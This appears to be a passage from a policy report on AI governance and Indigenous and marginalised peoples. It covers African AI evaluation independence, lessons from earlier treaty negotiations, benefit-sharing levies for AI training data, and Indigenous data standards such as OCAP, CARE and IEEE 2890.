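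*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looks for the paradox in AI evaluation, the testing of AI systems for abilities, errors and dangers. Evaluation is close to rule-making because a regulator who wants to ban unsafe systems needs someone to decide what counts as unsafe and to measure it. The paper distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, funding and access to models that the test needs.

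They searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They closely examined 47 of more than 200 candidate sources and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project independently from public documents, then discussed disagreements until they agreed.

| Arrangement | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | African participants' independence |
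|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or outsiders with Africans | Outsiders | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | Africans | Outsiders, or no infrastructure used | 5 | Partial in three; two ran no models |
| Constrained independence | Africans | Africans, at least in part | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

African teams that controlled only the design of their projects never gained more than partial independence. The pan-African research community Masakhane, for example, designed a benchmark for African languages called Uhura, but ran it through companies' commercial interfaces using free credits from OpenAI. The two projects that reached high independence controlled their own resources. One was a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which needed only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips and paid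 for it with a foundation grant.

A lack of hardware does not always explain why African researchers have a limited role in AI research. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona, and the study used a single consumer-grade graphics card. Ten African clinicians and researchers are co-authors, but the paper credits them with collecting images, not with design or analysis.

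### Kenya's part in international testing

To find out whether poverty alone explained this, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They categorised what each of the network's ten members did in each test. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

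Kenya, the only African member, gained influence over time. In the February 2025 exercise its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks from their region to an international test of AI agents. But the lead institute ran those tasks and scored the results with its own tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice scoring mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tools.

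The division of work does not simply follow national income. Canada is rich, yet like Kenya it has no record of running models in any of the three exercises. Both countries may have preferred to concentrate on languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from documents whether an institute chose its role, and that a task missing from a report may still have been done.

The study also acknowledges that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because it counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. It treats a foundation grant as money the evaluator controls, but free cloud credits from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control. This is sensible during a project, when a company might withdraw credits, but a foundation can also decline to renew a grant, and all 12 projects depended on temporary resources.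 The study is good evidence that the pattern exists in these cases, but 12 projects are too few to show how common it is.

Kenya's safety institute is also a government body, and Sunbird AI is a research organisation. Neither represents an Indigenous people such as the Ogiek, who live in Kenya's Mau Forest. The study's finding probably applies even more strongly to such peoples, since they have fewer resources than the state, but the researchers did not test this.

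Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. They also recommend written terms that last several years and the right to publish separately, and all of these are easy to check. By that standard, they judge that in the July 2025 exercise Kenya partly met the condition on designing the tests and did not meet the condition on running them.

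### When participation is more than a token

Some groups have changed or written rules, which is the strongest reply to the charge of tokenism. Disabled people's organisations helped turn a voluntary code into a legal duty. Indigenous experts wrote the IEEE standard on the provenance of Indigenous data. The Kenyan fraud tasks are a smaller success, but without them the July 2025 exercise would have missed risks that matter to Kenyans.

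The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 suggests that who writes a text affects what goes into it. According to Okolo and Raji, dozens of experts from across the continent contributed. Like European texts, the strategy covers bias and data protection, but it also treats environmental harm and threats to African values, including the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity, as major categories of risk. The strategy is not binding, and having African authors does not mean that Africa's Indigenous peoples helped shape it.

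A defender of the UN's processes could add that influence often takes decades. The Permanent Forum has no power to make rules, but its chair says it helped lead to UNDRIP, and governments now quote that declaration when they talk about AI. Delegates who get only two minutes to speak may still supply a phrase that a government uses later.

The advisory route can also be strengthened without a new treaty. Governments could let the Permanent Forum nominate candidates for the scientific panel when the current members' terms end in 2029. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue could publish Indigenous proposals with a written reason for accepting or rejecting each one. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus also wants funding for digital infrastructure and AI education that communities control directly.

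## What gave Indigenous and marginalised peoples influence over other treaties?

Most UN meetings on AI let Indigenous organisations speak but leave the decisions to governments. Earlier negotiations on human rights, patents, biodiversity and labour gave affected groups a wider range of powers, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Example | What the group could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | Council of Europe's AI convention, 2024 | Civil society groups could sit in plenary meetings but not in the drafting group |
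| Speak | ILO convention on Indigenous peoples, 1989 | Indigenous organisations could make short statements |
| Propose text with a state's backing | WIPO treaty on genetic resources, 2024 | The Indigenous Caucus could join small negotiating groups |
| Sit in the drafting group | UN disability convention, 2006 | Disability organisations helped write the first draft as members |
| Vote | International Labour Organization (ILO) | Workers' delegates hold a quarter of the votes |
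| Withhold consent | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, 2010 | A community can refuse access to its knowledge, as far as national law allows |

A people's power to withhold consent applies to the use of its knowledge after the treaty exists. No people could have stopped the treaty itself in any of these cases.

### The drafting of UNDRIP

UNDRIP, the UN's declaration on Indigenous rights, began in a working group of five independent experts, which the UN set up in 1982. Any Indigenous person could attend and speak without the accreditation that UN meetings normally require, and from 1985 a UN fund paid for some of them to travel to Geneva. The experts began drafting that year, led by Erica-Irene Daes, a Greek lawyer. Indigenous delegates proposed wording and commented on successive drafts. The experts decided what went into the draft, but they did not take instructions from governments.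 They finished in 1993, and their parent body, also made up of experts, approved the draft in 1994.

Governments took over the drafting in 1995, in a new working group where only states could adopt text. Many Indigenous delegates walked out in 1996 because they wanted equal standing. For years most of them insisted that states adopt the 1994 draft unchanged, and by 2004 the group had provisionally agreed on only two of the draft's 45 articles. In 2006 the chair, Luis-Enrique Chávez of Peru, put forward a compromise text.

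States weakened several passages of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples that would matter for data. The 1994 draft said that states "shall obtain" Indigenous peoples' consent before adopting laws that may affect them, while article 19 of the final text requires states to consult them "in order to obtain" it. Under the earlier wording, a government could hardly have argued that consultation on an AI law was enough. The draft also recognised Indigenous peoples' "full ownership" of their cultural and intellectual property, but article 31 of the final text omits that phrase.

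The Human Rights Council adopted the compromise in June 2006 by 30 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. That November, Namibia, acting for the African Group, persuaded a General Assembly committee to postpone a decision. The vote was 82 to 67, with 25 abstentions. African governments worried about secession and about who would count as Indigenous. Mexico, Guatemala and Peru negotiated amendments with them, and Indigenous representatives then had to decide quickly whether to accept the result. The most important change, in article 46, rules out reading the declaration as permission to break up an existing state.

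The Assembly adopted UNDRIP in September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later reversed their position. Australia did so in 2009 after a change of government. New Zealand's government depended partly on the Māori Party, whose co-leader, Pita Sharples, announced the reversal at the UN in April 2010. Canada and the United States followed later that year, both with qualifications. The United States said it understood consent to mean meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, not necessarily their agreement.

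### The disability convention

Disabled people's organisations had a stronger formal position in the talks on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Mexico proposed the treaty in 2001, and a committee open to all states first met in 2002. In 2003 the committee created a working group to write a draft. Its members were 27 governments, one national human rights institution and 12 non-governmental organisations. Non-governmental organisations chose these 12 themselves, and most of the 12 were organisations of disabled people. For two weeks in January 2004, their members proposed and debated wording alongside diplomats.

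The working group's draft became the basis for the negotiations. States made the final decisions, but the organisations remained present, and some governments included disabled people in their delegations. More than 70 organisations coordinated their positions through the International Disability Caucus.

Disability organisations could object when governments tried to narrow the text of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. In August 2006 the drafting committee approved the convention with a footnote that gave "legal capacity" a weaker meaning in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. A state could then have recognised a disabled person's right to own a house, for example, while denying that person the power to sell it. Disability organisations and several governments objected, and the committee deleted the footnote before the UN General Assembly adopted the convention without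 a vote that December.

Organisations of psychiatric survivors wanted an explicit ban on forced treatment but did not get one. Article 17 gives disabled people only a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity on an equal basis with others. The convention mentions Indigenous origin only in its preamble.

More than 190 parties have since joined the convention. The United States signed it, but in 2012 its Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to approve ratification. Article 4 requires governments to consult closely with disabled people's organisations when making laws and policies to implement the convention, so the groups that helped write the treaty also gained a role in applying it.

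Who sat in the working group only partly explains the high number of ratifications. Disability rights can be expensive, but they do not challenge a state's control of territory, which was what alarmed many governments about UNDRIP.

### The WIPO treaty on genetic resources

The treaty closest to the dispute over AI training data concerns patents. Companies have long developed drugs, seeds and cosmetics from plants whose uses they learned from Indigenous communities. In 2000 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, created a committee to address this practice. WIPO's members adopted the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge in May 2024.

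Suppose a company applies for a patent on a burn cream based on a Peruvian plant and Quechua healers' knowledge of it. Under the treaty, as WIPO summarises it, the company must name the plant's country of origin and the people who provided the knowledge. If it does not know these, it must name its source, such as a botanical garden or a database. If it does not know the source either, it must declare that.

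The patent office has no duty to check the answer. A company that leaves something out can normally correct the application, and a country may not cancel a patent solely because of the omission unless the company acted with fraudulent intent. The duty to disclose does not cover applications filed before the treaty takes effect. The company does not have to show that the healers consented or that it will pay them. Disclosure could still help the healers, who might otherwise never learn of the patent. The South Centre's *Understanding the New WIPO Treaty on Intellectual Property Genetic Resources* (2024) describes these rules as minimum standards that leave states considerable flexibility.

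Indigenous delegates had better access to the talks than other observers. Goss, who chaired the committee from 2016 to 2022, explains in *25 Years in the Making* (2025) that Indigenous delegates could join informal meetings and small contact groups. They still needed a member state to support any wording they proposed. This is a serious limit for a people in dispute with its own government, although another government can sponsor the proposal.

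The United States, Japan, South Korea and the pharmaceutical industry opposed compulsory disclosure. Supporters included a large group of countries from the Global South, a smaller mixed group led first by Switzerland and then by Australia, and several EU members. The EU had proposed its own disclosure rule in 2005. According to Goss, opponents had him removed as chair in 2022 to prevent a final conference. He wrote the text on which the treaty is based, so he has an interest in this version of events, but the committee did fail to agree at its next meeting on which text to use.

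The war in Ukraine then helped break the deadlock. WIPO normally decides by consensus, but in July 2022, when Russia objected to a proposal for technical assistance to Ukraine, members voted on it. The African Group saw that voting had become possible and proposed a final conference on genetic resources, along with one on design law that richer countries wanted. The Assembly agreed by consensus, partly to avoid further votes. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, who later became interim chair of the UN working group on data governance, presided over the conference on genetic resources.

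Indigenous Peoples and local communities will have seats but no votes in the assembly that oversees the treaty. Speaking for the Indigenous Caucus at the close of the conference, María Eugenia Choque Quispe, an Aymara leader from Bolivia, called the treaty a "first step", according to a transcript in Paula Graciela Kahn's *Indigenous Caucus Closing Statement* (2024). The Native American Rights Fund's *Agenda Item 17 on the Outcome of the Diplomatic Conference* (2024) welcomed the treaty as historic but limited, and said it would be a true success only once it was in force and countries were applying it. The treaty needs 15 ratifications to enter into force. ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) counted four in July 2026: Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru.

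The treaty also leaves out most of what an AI company would want from the Zapotec elder in the earlier example. Stories, songs and designs count as "traditional cultural expressions", which the same committee is still discussing, along with traditional knowledge in general. According to Goss, governments are close to agreeing on definitions, but the drafts he examined contained four competing versions of the scope of protection. The United States and Japan have since proposed a survey of national laws, which the African Group and others fear would cause further delay.

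IP-Watch's *WIPO IGC seeks progress on Traditional Knowledge, Cultural Expressions* (2026) reports that the Tulalip Tribes, speaking for the Indigenous caucus at the committee's March 2026 meeting, said the voluntary fund for its members' participation was empty. They asked WIPO to pay from its core budget. That July, most developing countries supported the idea, but the United States and other rich countries opposed it, according to ABS Canada. The March meeting was the first with an Indigenous chair, Laine Fisher, who is Māori. A chair can influence how the talks proceed, but the caucus still cannot propose text on its own.

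### The Biodiversity Convention and the Cali Fund

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity also covers traditional knowledge. Under Article 8(j), states should respect and preserve it, promote its wider use with the approval of those who hold it, and encourage the sharing of benefits. A temporary working group dealt with the article for more than two decades and let Indigenous representatives co-chair some of its sessions. At the Cali conference in 2024, governments replaced the group with a permanent body, which *From Ambition to Action* describes as the conference's most important institutional reform. The new body gives Indigenous delegates a regular place to raise these subjects, but it advises the full conference, where only states can adopt decisions.

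The convention and its 2010 Nagoya Protocol set up a system called access and benefit-sharing. According to *Indigenous microorganisms and benefit sharing*, users of a genetic resource must obtain prior informed consent from the country and the Indigenous communities concerned and negotiate terms. These can include royalties, joint research or training. A community that dislikes the terms can refuse, at least where its government has put that right into national law.

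Digital sequencing weakened this arrangement because researchers can now download a plant's genetic sequence from a public database without visiting the plant's country of origin. Governments responded with a pooled payment system. Its Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025, covers publicly available sequence data. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* lists three thresholds for contributions: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Companies in sectors such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, agriculture and biotechnology should contribute if they exceed two of them. The suggested rate is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue, so a company with $100 million in sales and $8 million in profit would contribute $80,000 or $100,000. Universities and public databases do not have to pay, but they should share other benefits,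 such as training.

At least half of the money is supposed to support needs that Indigenous Peoples and local communities identify themselves. It can reach them through governments or directly through institutions they choose.

The Cali Fund has had almost nothing to share so far. By 20 October 2026, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Half of that would be about $3,540 for all the world's Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Prozomix gave $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000, and two other companies had promised $3,571. The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year.

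The payments are voluntary, so a company that contributes bears a cost its competitors do not. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had, or was discussing, a law encouraging companies to pay. Companies have also asked how the fund will use their money and whether they might have to pay again under national law. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation thinks the fund's design rests on mistaken assumptions about how companies use genetic data to discover medicines.

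Governments discussed the fund again in Yerevan that October. The president's draft decision, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to develop the system further and report to the next conference, but neither measure requires anyone to pay. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts and will next meet in Quito in 2028.

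### Standing seats in the Arctic Council and the ILO

Indigenous delegates at WIPO need a sponsor for each proposal, but the Arctic Council includes six Indigenous organisations as Permanent Participants, among them the Inuit Circumpolar Council and the Saami Council. Eight states founded the council in 1996: Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. The Permanent Participants can propose agenda items and projects, and the states must consult them fully before making decisions.

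Only the member states of the Arctic Council make its decisions, by consensus, and they must outnumber the Indigenous Permanent Participants. The Permanent Participants' influence therefore depends on how reluctant governments are to overrule people in the same meeting. The council mainly produces research and recommendations, although its members have negotiated three binding agreements under its auspices, including one on search and rescue.

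A government can also pressure an Indigenous organisation that holds a permanent seat. In 2012 Russia's justice ministry suspended RAIPON, the organisation for Indigenous peoples of the Russian North, over its legal paperwork. RAIPON reopened in 2013 and chose a leader from the ruling party. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other seven governments paused their participation in the Arctic Council, and the Permanent Participants had no vote on that decision.

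At the ILO, founded in 1919, affected people's representatives vote. Each country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Governments must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. Each delegate votes independently, and a new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

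If 100 countries sent full delegations and everyone voted, governments would have 200 votes, employers 100 and workers 100. Passing a convention would take 267 votes, so governments could not do it alone. Governments and employers together would have 300, enough to pass a convention that every worker delegate opposed. A quarter of the votes gives workers strong bargaining power but no veto, because they would need 34 votes from other delegates to block a convention.

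This design has helped some workers with little power. In 2011 the conference adopted a convention on domestic workers by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions. Domestic workers' own organisations had campaigned for it, and some of their members had joined national delegations. The design helped Indigenous peoples less. They had no seats of their own when the ILO wrote Convention 169, the main binding treaty on their rights, in 1989, and they relied largely on workers' delegates to take up their proposals. Only 24 countries have ratified that convention.

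A data treaty could reserve one delegate in four for Indigenous peoples, as the ILO does for workers. Someone would then have to decide who speaks for the 69 Indigenous peoples of Mexico, and what happens to the reserved seat when a government denies that its country has any Indigenous peoples. The ILO can avoid most of these problems because nearly every country has trade unions, and its conference can reject a delegate whose selection broke the rules.

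### What helped, and where it failed

Outside money mattered in most of these negotiations. Without the UN's fund for Indigenous travel, the experts drafting UNDRIP would have heard mainly from organisations that could afford to travel to Geneva. A separate fund helped disability organisations from poorer countries attend the talks in New York. Voluntary funds are fragile, though, as WIPO's shows, and governments that oppose a treaty may also decide whether its supporters can afford to attend.

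Indigenous delegates and disabled people joined early enough to put their ideas into the first drafts of UNDRIP and the disability convention, so governments had to argue for removing those ideas. But the experts working on UNDRIP approved their draft 13 years before the Assembly adopted the declaration, and states used much of that time to weaken it. The disability convention took less than three years from working group to adoption. Joining early probably helps most when the same groups can stay until the end.

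All of the groups needed friendly governments, but those governments' support depended on the subject. The African Group delayed UNDRIP in 2006 and rescued the WIPO treaty in 2022. New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, coordinated the disability working group and later chaired the whole negotiation, yet New Zealand voted against UNDRIP nine months after the Assembly adopted the disability convention. An Indigenous caucus that relied on only one of these allies for a data treaty would take a considerable risk.

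When organisations agreed on a common position, governments found it harder to pick the one whose views suited them. The International Disability Caucus could propose one amendment on behalf of dozens of groups. Indigenous delegates, who came from peoples with different languages and different relations with their states, found it harder to unite. Their shared demand that the 1994 draft stay unchanged protected it for years but also contributed to the stalemate. In 2004 several delegates went on hunger strike to oppose weakening the draft, while others were already discussing changes.

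### Benefit-sharing for AI training data

Several writers want to extend benefit-sharing from plants to AI. *Preventing AI Extractivism* (Schulz and Loewen-Colón, 2026, *AI & Society*) argues for combining Indigenous data justice with access and benefit-sharing in the governance of AI data. Benefit-sharing and AI are already linked for genetic data. Evo 2, an AI model from the Arc Institute and Nvidia, was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA from more than 100,000 species. Thomas notes in *Large Looting Models* that the Cali decision lists AI companies among those expected to pay. He thinks it may be the first UN decision to accept that they should pay for training data.

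Thomas cites a rough estimate that six large technology companies, none of which paid, would together have owed between $1.5 billion and $3.74 billion for 2024. The estimate seems to apply the Cali rates to the companies' entire revenue and profit, including from online shopping and office software.

There are two ways to apply the idea to speech, text and images. In the first, which follows the Nagoya Protocol, a developer asks a community for permission and they agree on terms. The Zapotec community could refuse, ask for money, or allow a health service but not an advertiser to use the recording. This protects consent, but it is slow when a developer wants material from thousands of communities, and it comes too late for recordings that companies have already copied.

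Payments under profit-sharing contracts can also be hard to check and slow to arrive. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, collects samples through agreements with communities and promises them a small part of any profit from its products. Thomas objects that no outsider can check which samples led to which product. He also argues that the company's present value lies in the data collection itself, which attracts investors before there is any profit to share. The same could happen at an AI start-up that raises large sums while losing money. A community would be safer charging for access, as the holder of the South African speech dataset does, or asking for shares in the company.

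The second way is a levy like the Cali Fund's, where the developer pays a percentage into a common pool and nobody traces individual contributions. This avoids the tracing problem that ODET, the UN's digital office, described. *Intellectual property rights and the global exchange of molecular plant technologies* proposes a small tax on seed sales because individual genetic sequences are virtually untraceable. Tracing may be getting harder for traditional knowledge too. At an event reported by WHO (2026), the law professor Margo Bagley said AI could speed up the discovery of drugs based on such knowledge while obscuring what its holders contributed.

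But companies can pay into a pool without asking any community's permission. Thomas calls the Cali Fund a step backwards because companies once had to negotiate with a particular community, which could say no. The sums per person might also be tiny. At the Cali rate, an AI developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million. If half went to Indigenous peoples, that would be about one cent for each of the world's 476 million Indigenous people. The money could still pay for language archives or lawyers, but it would not compensate a community for a sacred story it never wanted to share.

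Combining consent with a levy seems better than using either alone. Developers could be required to get consent for material that communities still control, and to pay a compulsory levy for what they have already copied. Countries could make paying the levy a condition of selling AI services in their markets, since the Cali Fund shows the weakness of relying on voluntary payment. The proposed seed tax would pay recipients directly, because national treasuries might absorb the money into general revenue. An AI levy would need the same rule, with Indigenous institutions deciding how to spend their share.

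Both parts would depend on knowing what material a developer used. A disclosure duty modelled on the WIPO treaty could require companies to name the peoples whose material is in their training data, or to say that they do not know. It would need an authority with the power to inspect the datasets, whereas the WIPO treaty does not require patent offices to make such checks. Governments could put a disclosure rule for AI into their own laws without waiting for the treaty's review of new technologies, which is due four years after the treaty enters into force.

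## What rules have Indigenous Peoples written for their own data, and how do they work?

Since the 1990s, Indigenous organisations have been writing rules on how to record where data came from, who may use it and where it is kept. A law requiring AI developers to disclose whose material they train on would achieve little without records of where the material came from. Nearly all of these rules are voluntary, and they work best when a people holds the data itself or can refuse access to it.

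### OCAP and the First Nations health survey

In 1994 Canada's federal government excluded First Nations people living on reserves from three major national population surveys. This left First Nations with little information for planning services such as a diabetes clinic. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents their chiefs, formed a committee in 1996 to design a health survey that First Nations would run themselves. At a committee meeting in 1998, Cathryn George of the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians suggested the acronym OCA, for ownership, control and access. The committee soon added a P for possession.

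The First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC), a non-profit with a mandate from the chiefs, now looks after the OCAP® principles. In its *Understanding OCAP®*, ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of research, from planning to managing the results. Access means that First Nations can get data about themselves wherever it is, and can decide who else sees their collective information. Possession is physical control of the data.

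The committee was right to add possession. A ministry that keeps a First Nation's health records on its own server can copy them or link them to other files, whatever the terms of the ownership agreement. Journalists and companies may also be able to request them under access-to-information law. A First Nations organisation that holds the records can refuse such uses and requests.

The survey showed that people would cooperate on these terms. Its first full phase gathered more than 22,600 responses, 80 per cent of the target sample, from 238 communities, according to FNIGC's *Our History*. But the money still comes largely from the federal government, and a later government could cut it. In its 2019 budget, the government promised permanent funding for this and other surveys of Indigenous peoples, and in its 2021 budget it proposed C$73.5 million over three years for a First Nations data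 governance strategy.

### From OCAP to CARE

In 2018 Indigenous academics, practitioners and their allies met in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft principles for use in any country. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) explains that they drew on OCAP and on Māori, Aboriginal Australian, Métis and Inuit documents. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), an international network, released the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

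The German archive in the earlier example might hold fifty hours of Zapotec speech that two companies want to use. One is building an interpreting tool for clinics in southern Mexico. The other wants a voice for advertisements and offers more money. Under the principle of collective benefit, the archive would prefer the clinic tool unless the advertiser could show what the community would gain.

Authority to control moves the decision from the archive's director to the community's own authorities. The director, however well-meaning, would have to put both offers to them, and they might reject both.

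Responsibility would mean that the archive pays to train Zapotec speakers to transcribe and catalogue the recordings, instead of giving all the work to students in Germany. The archive would also tell the community how people were using the collection.

Ethics covers harm and future uses. If the elder agreed in 1998 to help with a dictionary, the archive would ask again before cloning the elder's voice, and the community would judge what counted as harm.

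CARE responds to the FAIR principles of 2016, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A biologist follows FAIR by giving a dataset a permanent identifier, a standard description and a clear licence. The archive could publish a catalogue entry, keep the recording behind a login and still comply, because "accessible" does not have to mean open to everyone. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat the two sets of principles as complementary, and want people who look after data to "Be FAIR and CARE".

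The FAIR and CARE principles fit together less neatly when computers process the data. FAIR emphasises helping computers find and process data, which also helps a developer's web crawler. A well-described, openly licensed collection is much easier to add to a training set than recordings on cassette. CARE's principle of "authority to control" means very little unless a community's refusal prevails, even when FAIR would make the refused use easy.

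Carroll and colleagues describe CARE as a shift from regulated consultation to "value-based relationships", which suits a museum that wants a relationship with a community. But CARE has no regulator or complaints procedure, so a company that does not want such a relationship can ignore the principles.

### IEEE 2890-2025

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2025), usually known as 2890, specifies what a database should contain about the provenance of data, meaning its origin and later history. CARE does not specify what a database should contain. IEEE authorised the project on 3 June 2020. Its board approved the text on 10 September 2025, and IEEE published it on 14 November.

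Stephanie Russo Carroll, a public health scholar and citizen of the Native Village of Kluti-Kaah in Alaska, chaired the working group. The vice-chair was Jane Anderson of New York University, who co-founded Local Contexts, a non-profit that makes labels for Indigenous data. Randy Akee, a Harvard economist of Native Hawaiian descent, was secretary and led a subgroup on scope and purpose. Camille Callison, a librarian and member of the Tahltan Nation, chaired an Indigenous caucus within the group. These details come from Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process to codify world’s* (2025).

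Normally only IEEE members can comment on such a draft. But after more than three years of work, the group also gave it to Indigenous people and organisations outside IEEE who asked for it, according to GIDA's *IEEE Provenance*. GIDA held webinars and sent Indigenous participants the draft with a feedback form. It checked that each respondent was Indigenous or an authorised representative of a community, and recorded their countries so it could approach regions with few replies. GIDA posted a recording of the first webinar. The second, in June 2023, began at 10 p.m. UTC, which was mid-morning in New Zealand and 1 a.m. in Kenya.

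This was more open than ordinary standards work, but it fell short of free, prior and informed consent because an individual could comment without a mandate from a people's own institutions. That shortfall matters less for a record-keeping format than it would for a licence to use the records.

According to IEEE, the document covers what provenance includes and when, where, how and in what format to disclose it. The information should connect data to people and place, stay with the data long term and, where appropriate, allow later benefit-sharing. Carroll adds that provenance should show how data has moved and changed. A good record for the Zapotec recording would therefore name the community and the village as well as the elder and the linguist. It would also list every institution that had held the file, note each transcription or edit, and state the community's conditions and how to contact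 its authorities.

The standard also uses the term "data actors" for everyone and everything that handles data, including devices, applications and algorithms. The people in charge remain responsible for what the software does. For example, a developer could not excuse a missing record by saying that a crawler had collected the file automatically.

IEEE 2890 is a recommended practice, which means it sets out preferred procedures, usually with the word "should", whereas a full IEEE standard sets requirements, usually with "shall". Nobody has to follow IEEE 2890, and a company that claims to follow it has more latitude than it would under a full standard. A buyer could remove that latitude with a contract that requires a complete provenance record. That requirement would go further than the provenance control in ISO/IEC 42001.

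A Canadian research council paid to make the standard free to read for at least the first year, and Local Contexts' *First global standard on Indigenous Peoples’ data* announced the free download.

### Labels and notices

Local Contexts offers 30 labels that a community can attach to recordings, photographs, specimens or datasets. Provenance labels identify the community, protocol labels explain its rules for sharing, and permission labels list the uses it allows. Each has a fixed icon, title and identifier, but the community can rewrite the description in its own words and language. Museums and researchers cannot apply labels themselves, so they use notices to disclose that Indigenous people may have rights in the material and to keep a place in the catalogue until a community adds its label.

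The best-documented case began in March 1890, when Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders. Harvard University became the rights holder, and the catalogue named Fewkes but not the singers. The Library of Congress sent cassette copies to the community in the early 1980s, but the cylinders were in such poor condition that nobody could make out the songs. Technicians later found a better way to recover the sound, and from 2015 Passamaquoddy elders identified the speakers and songs. They agreed to share more than 70 per cent of the recordings for education, provided that the catalogue named Passamaquoddy people and nobody used the recordings commercially. The library added a field for the labels to its catalogue. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) reports that building the relationship took years,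 longer than the software work.

Copyright law can't enforce the condition against commercial use, because copyright in the cylinders has expired. A music company could legally sample them. It would learn from the label that the Passamaquoddy object, which may be enough to stop a company that cares about its reputation.

Labels can also conflict with licences. A photograph might carry both a Creative Commons licence allowing anyone to reuse it with credit and a label restricting it to community use. Anderson and colleagues consider the two systems compatible and recommend dialogue when the terms clash. But a developer who relied on the licence would probably have the stronger legal position, and Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. An archive should therefore consult the community before choosing a licence.

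### The Te Hiku licence and the Māori Data Governance Model

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that kept its archive off the global platforms, shares its data under its own Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian, not its owner, and gives access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to, and return any benefits to Māori. In 2021, after combining archival recordings with new ones from fluent speakers, it released a speech recognition model for te reo Māori that was 92 per cent accurate, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*.

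The licence is stronger than a label because Te Hiku controls the files. An applicant must accept the terms to get the data, and Te Hiku could sue for breach of contract if the applicant sold the data. The contract does not bind someone else who finds a leaked copy. Te Hiku might still have a copyright claim over recordings it made, but that claim is uncertain.

Ministries hold far more Māori data than Te Hiku does. In 2023 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori organisation, published the Māori Data Governance Model for New Zealand's public service. The model has eight pou, or pillars, covering staff skills, infrastructure, collection, protection, access and repatriation, reuse, quality, and classification. If the education ministry wanted to use Māori pupils' records to predict truancy, officials following the model would involve Māori before designing the system. They would also decide who could approve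 the reuse, how sensitive the records were and where to store them. No statute requires officials to follow the model, but Māori can argue from the Waitangi Tribunal's reasoning on active protection that they should.

### From archive to training set

Applied to the Zapotec recording, the aims of IEEE 2890 would mean roughly the following.

| Holder | What it should do | What could make it comply |
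|---|---|---|
| Linguist in Mexico | Record the community, the place, who gave permission and for which uses | A funder's conditions or a university ethics committee |
| Archive in Germany | Publish this information with the audio, in a format other databases can read | Its agreement with the linguist or the community |
| Operator of the web crawler | Copy the information as well as the audio | The archive's copyright or terms of use, in some cases |
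| Company in the United States | Keep the record through every edit and training run | A customer's contract |

The information is most likely to be lost when a crawler collects the file. An archive usually keeps the label in a catalogue entry, on a different page from the audio, so a crawler looking for speech may download only the sound file and perhaps a transcript. Even if the archive has embedded the label in the file, the company will probably lose it when converting the audio to a standard format. For Whisper, OpenAI cut recordings into 30-second segments. A segment from the middle of the elder's story would have no title, village or condition attached unless an engineer had linked it to the original record.

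A trained model contains numerical weights, and nobody can attach the community's label to those the recording influenced. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) argues that rules should cover the model too. A community could, for instance, allow training on condition that the developer never used the model for surveillance, but it would have to secure that promise before handing over the recording.

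No general law in the United States or the EU would require the developer to respect the label. American copyright law prohibits removing "copyright management information", which can include terms of use, but only if the person removing it knows, or has reason to know, that this will help someone infringe copyright. The community rarely holds that copyright, and fair use may mean there is no infringement.

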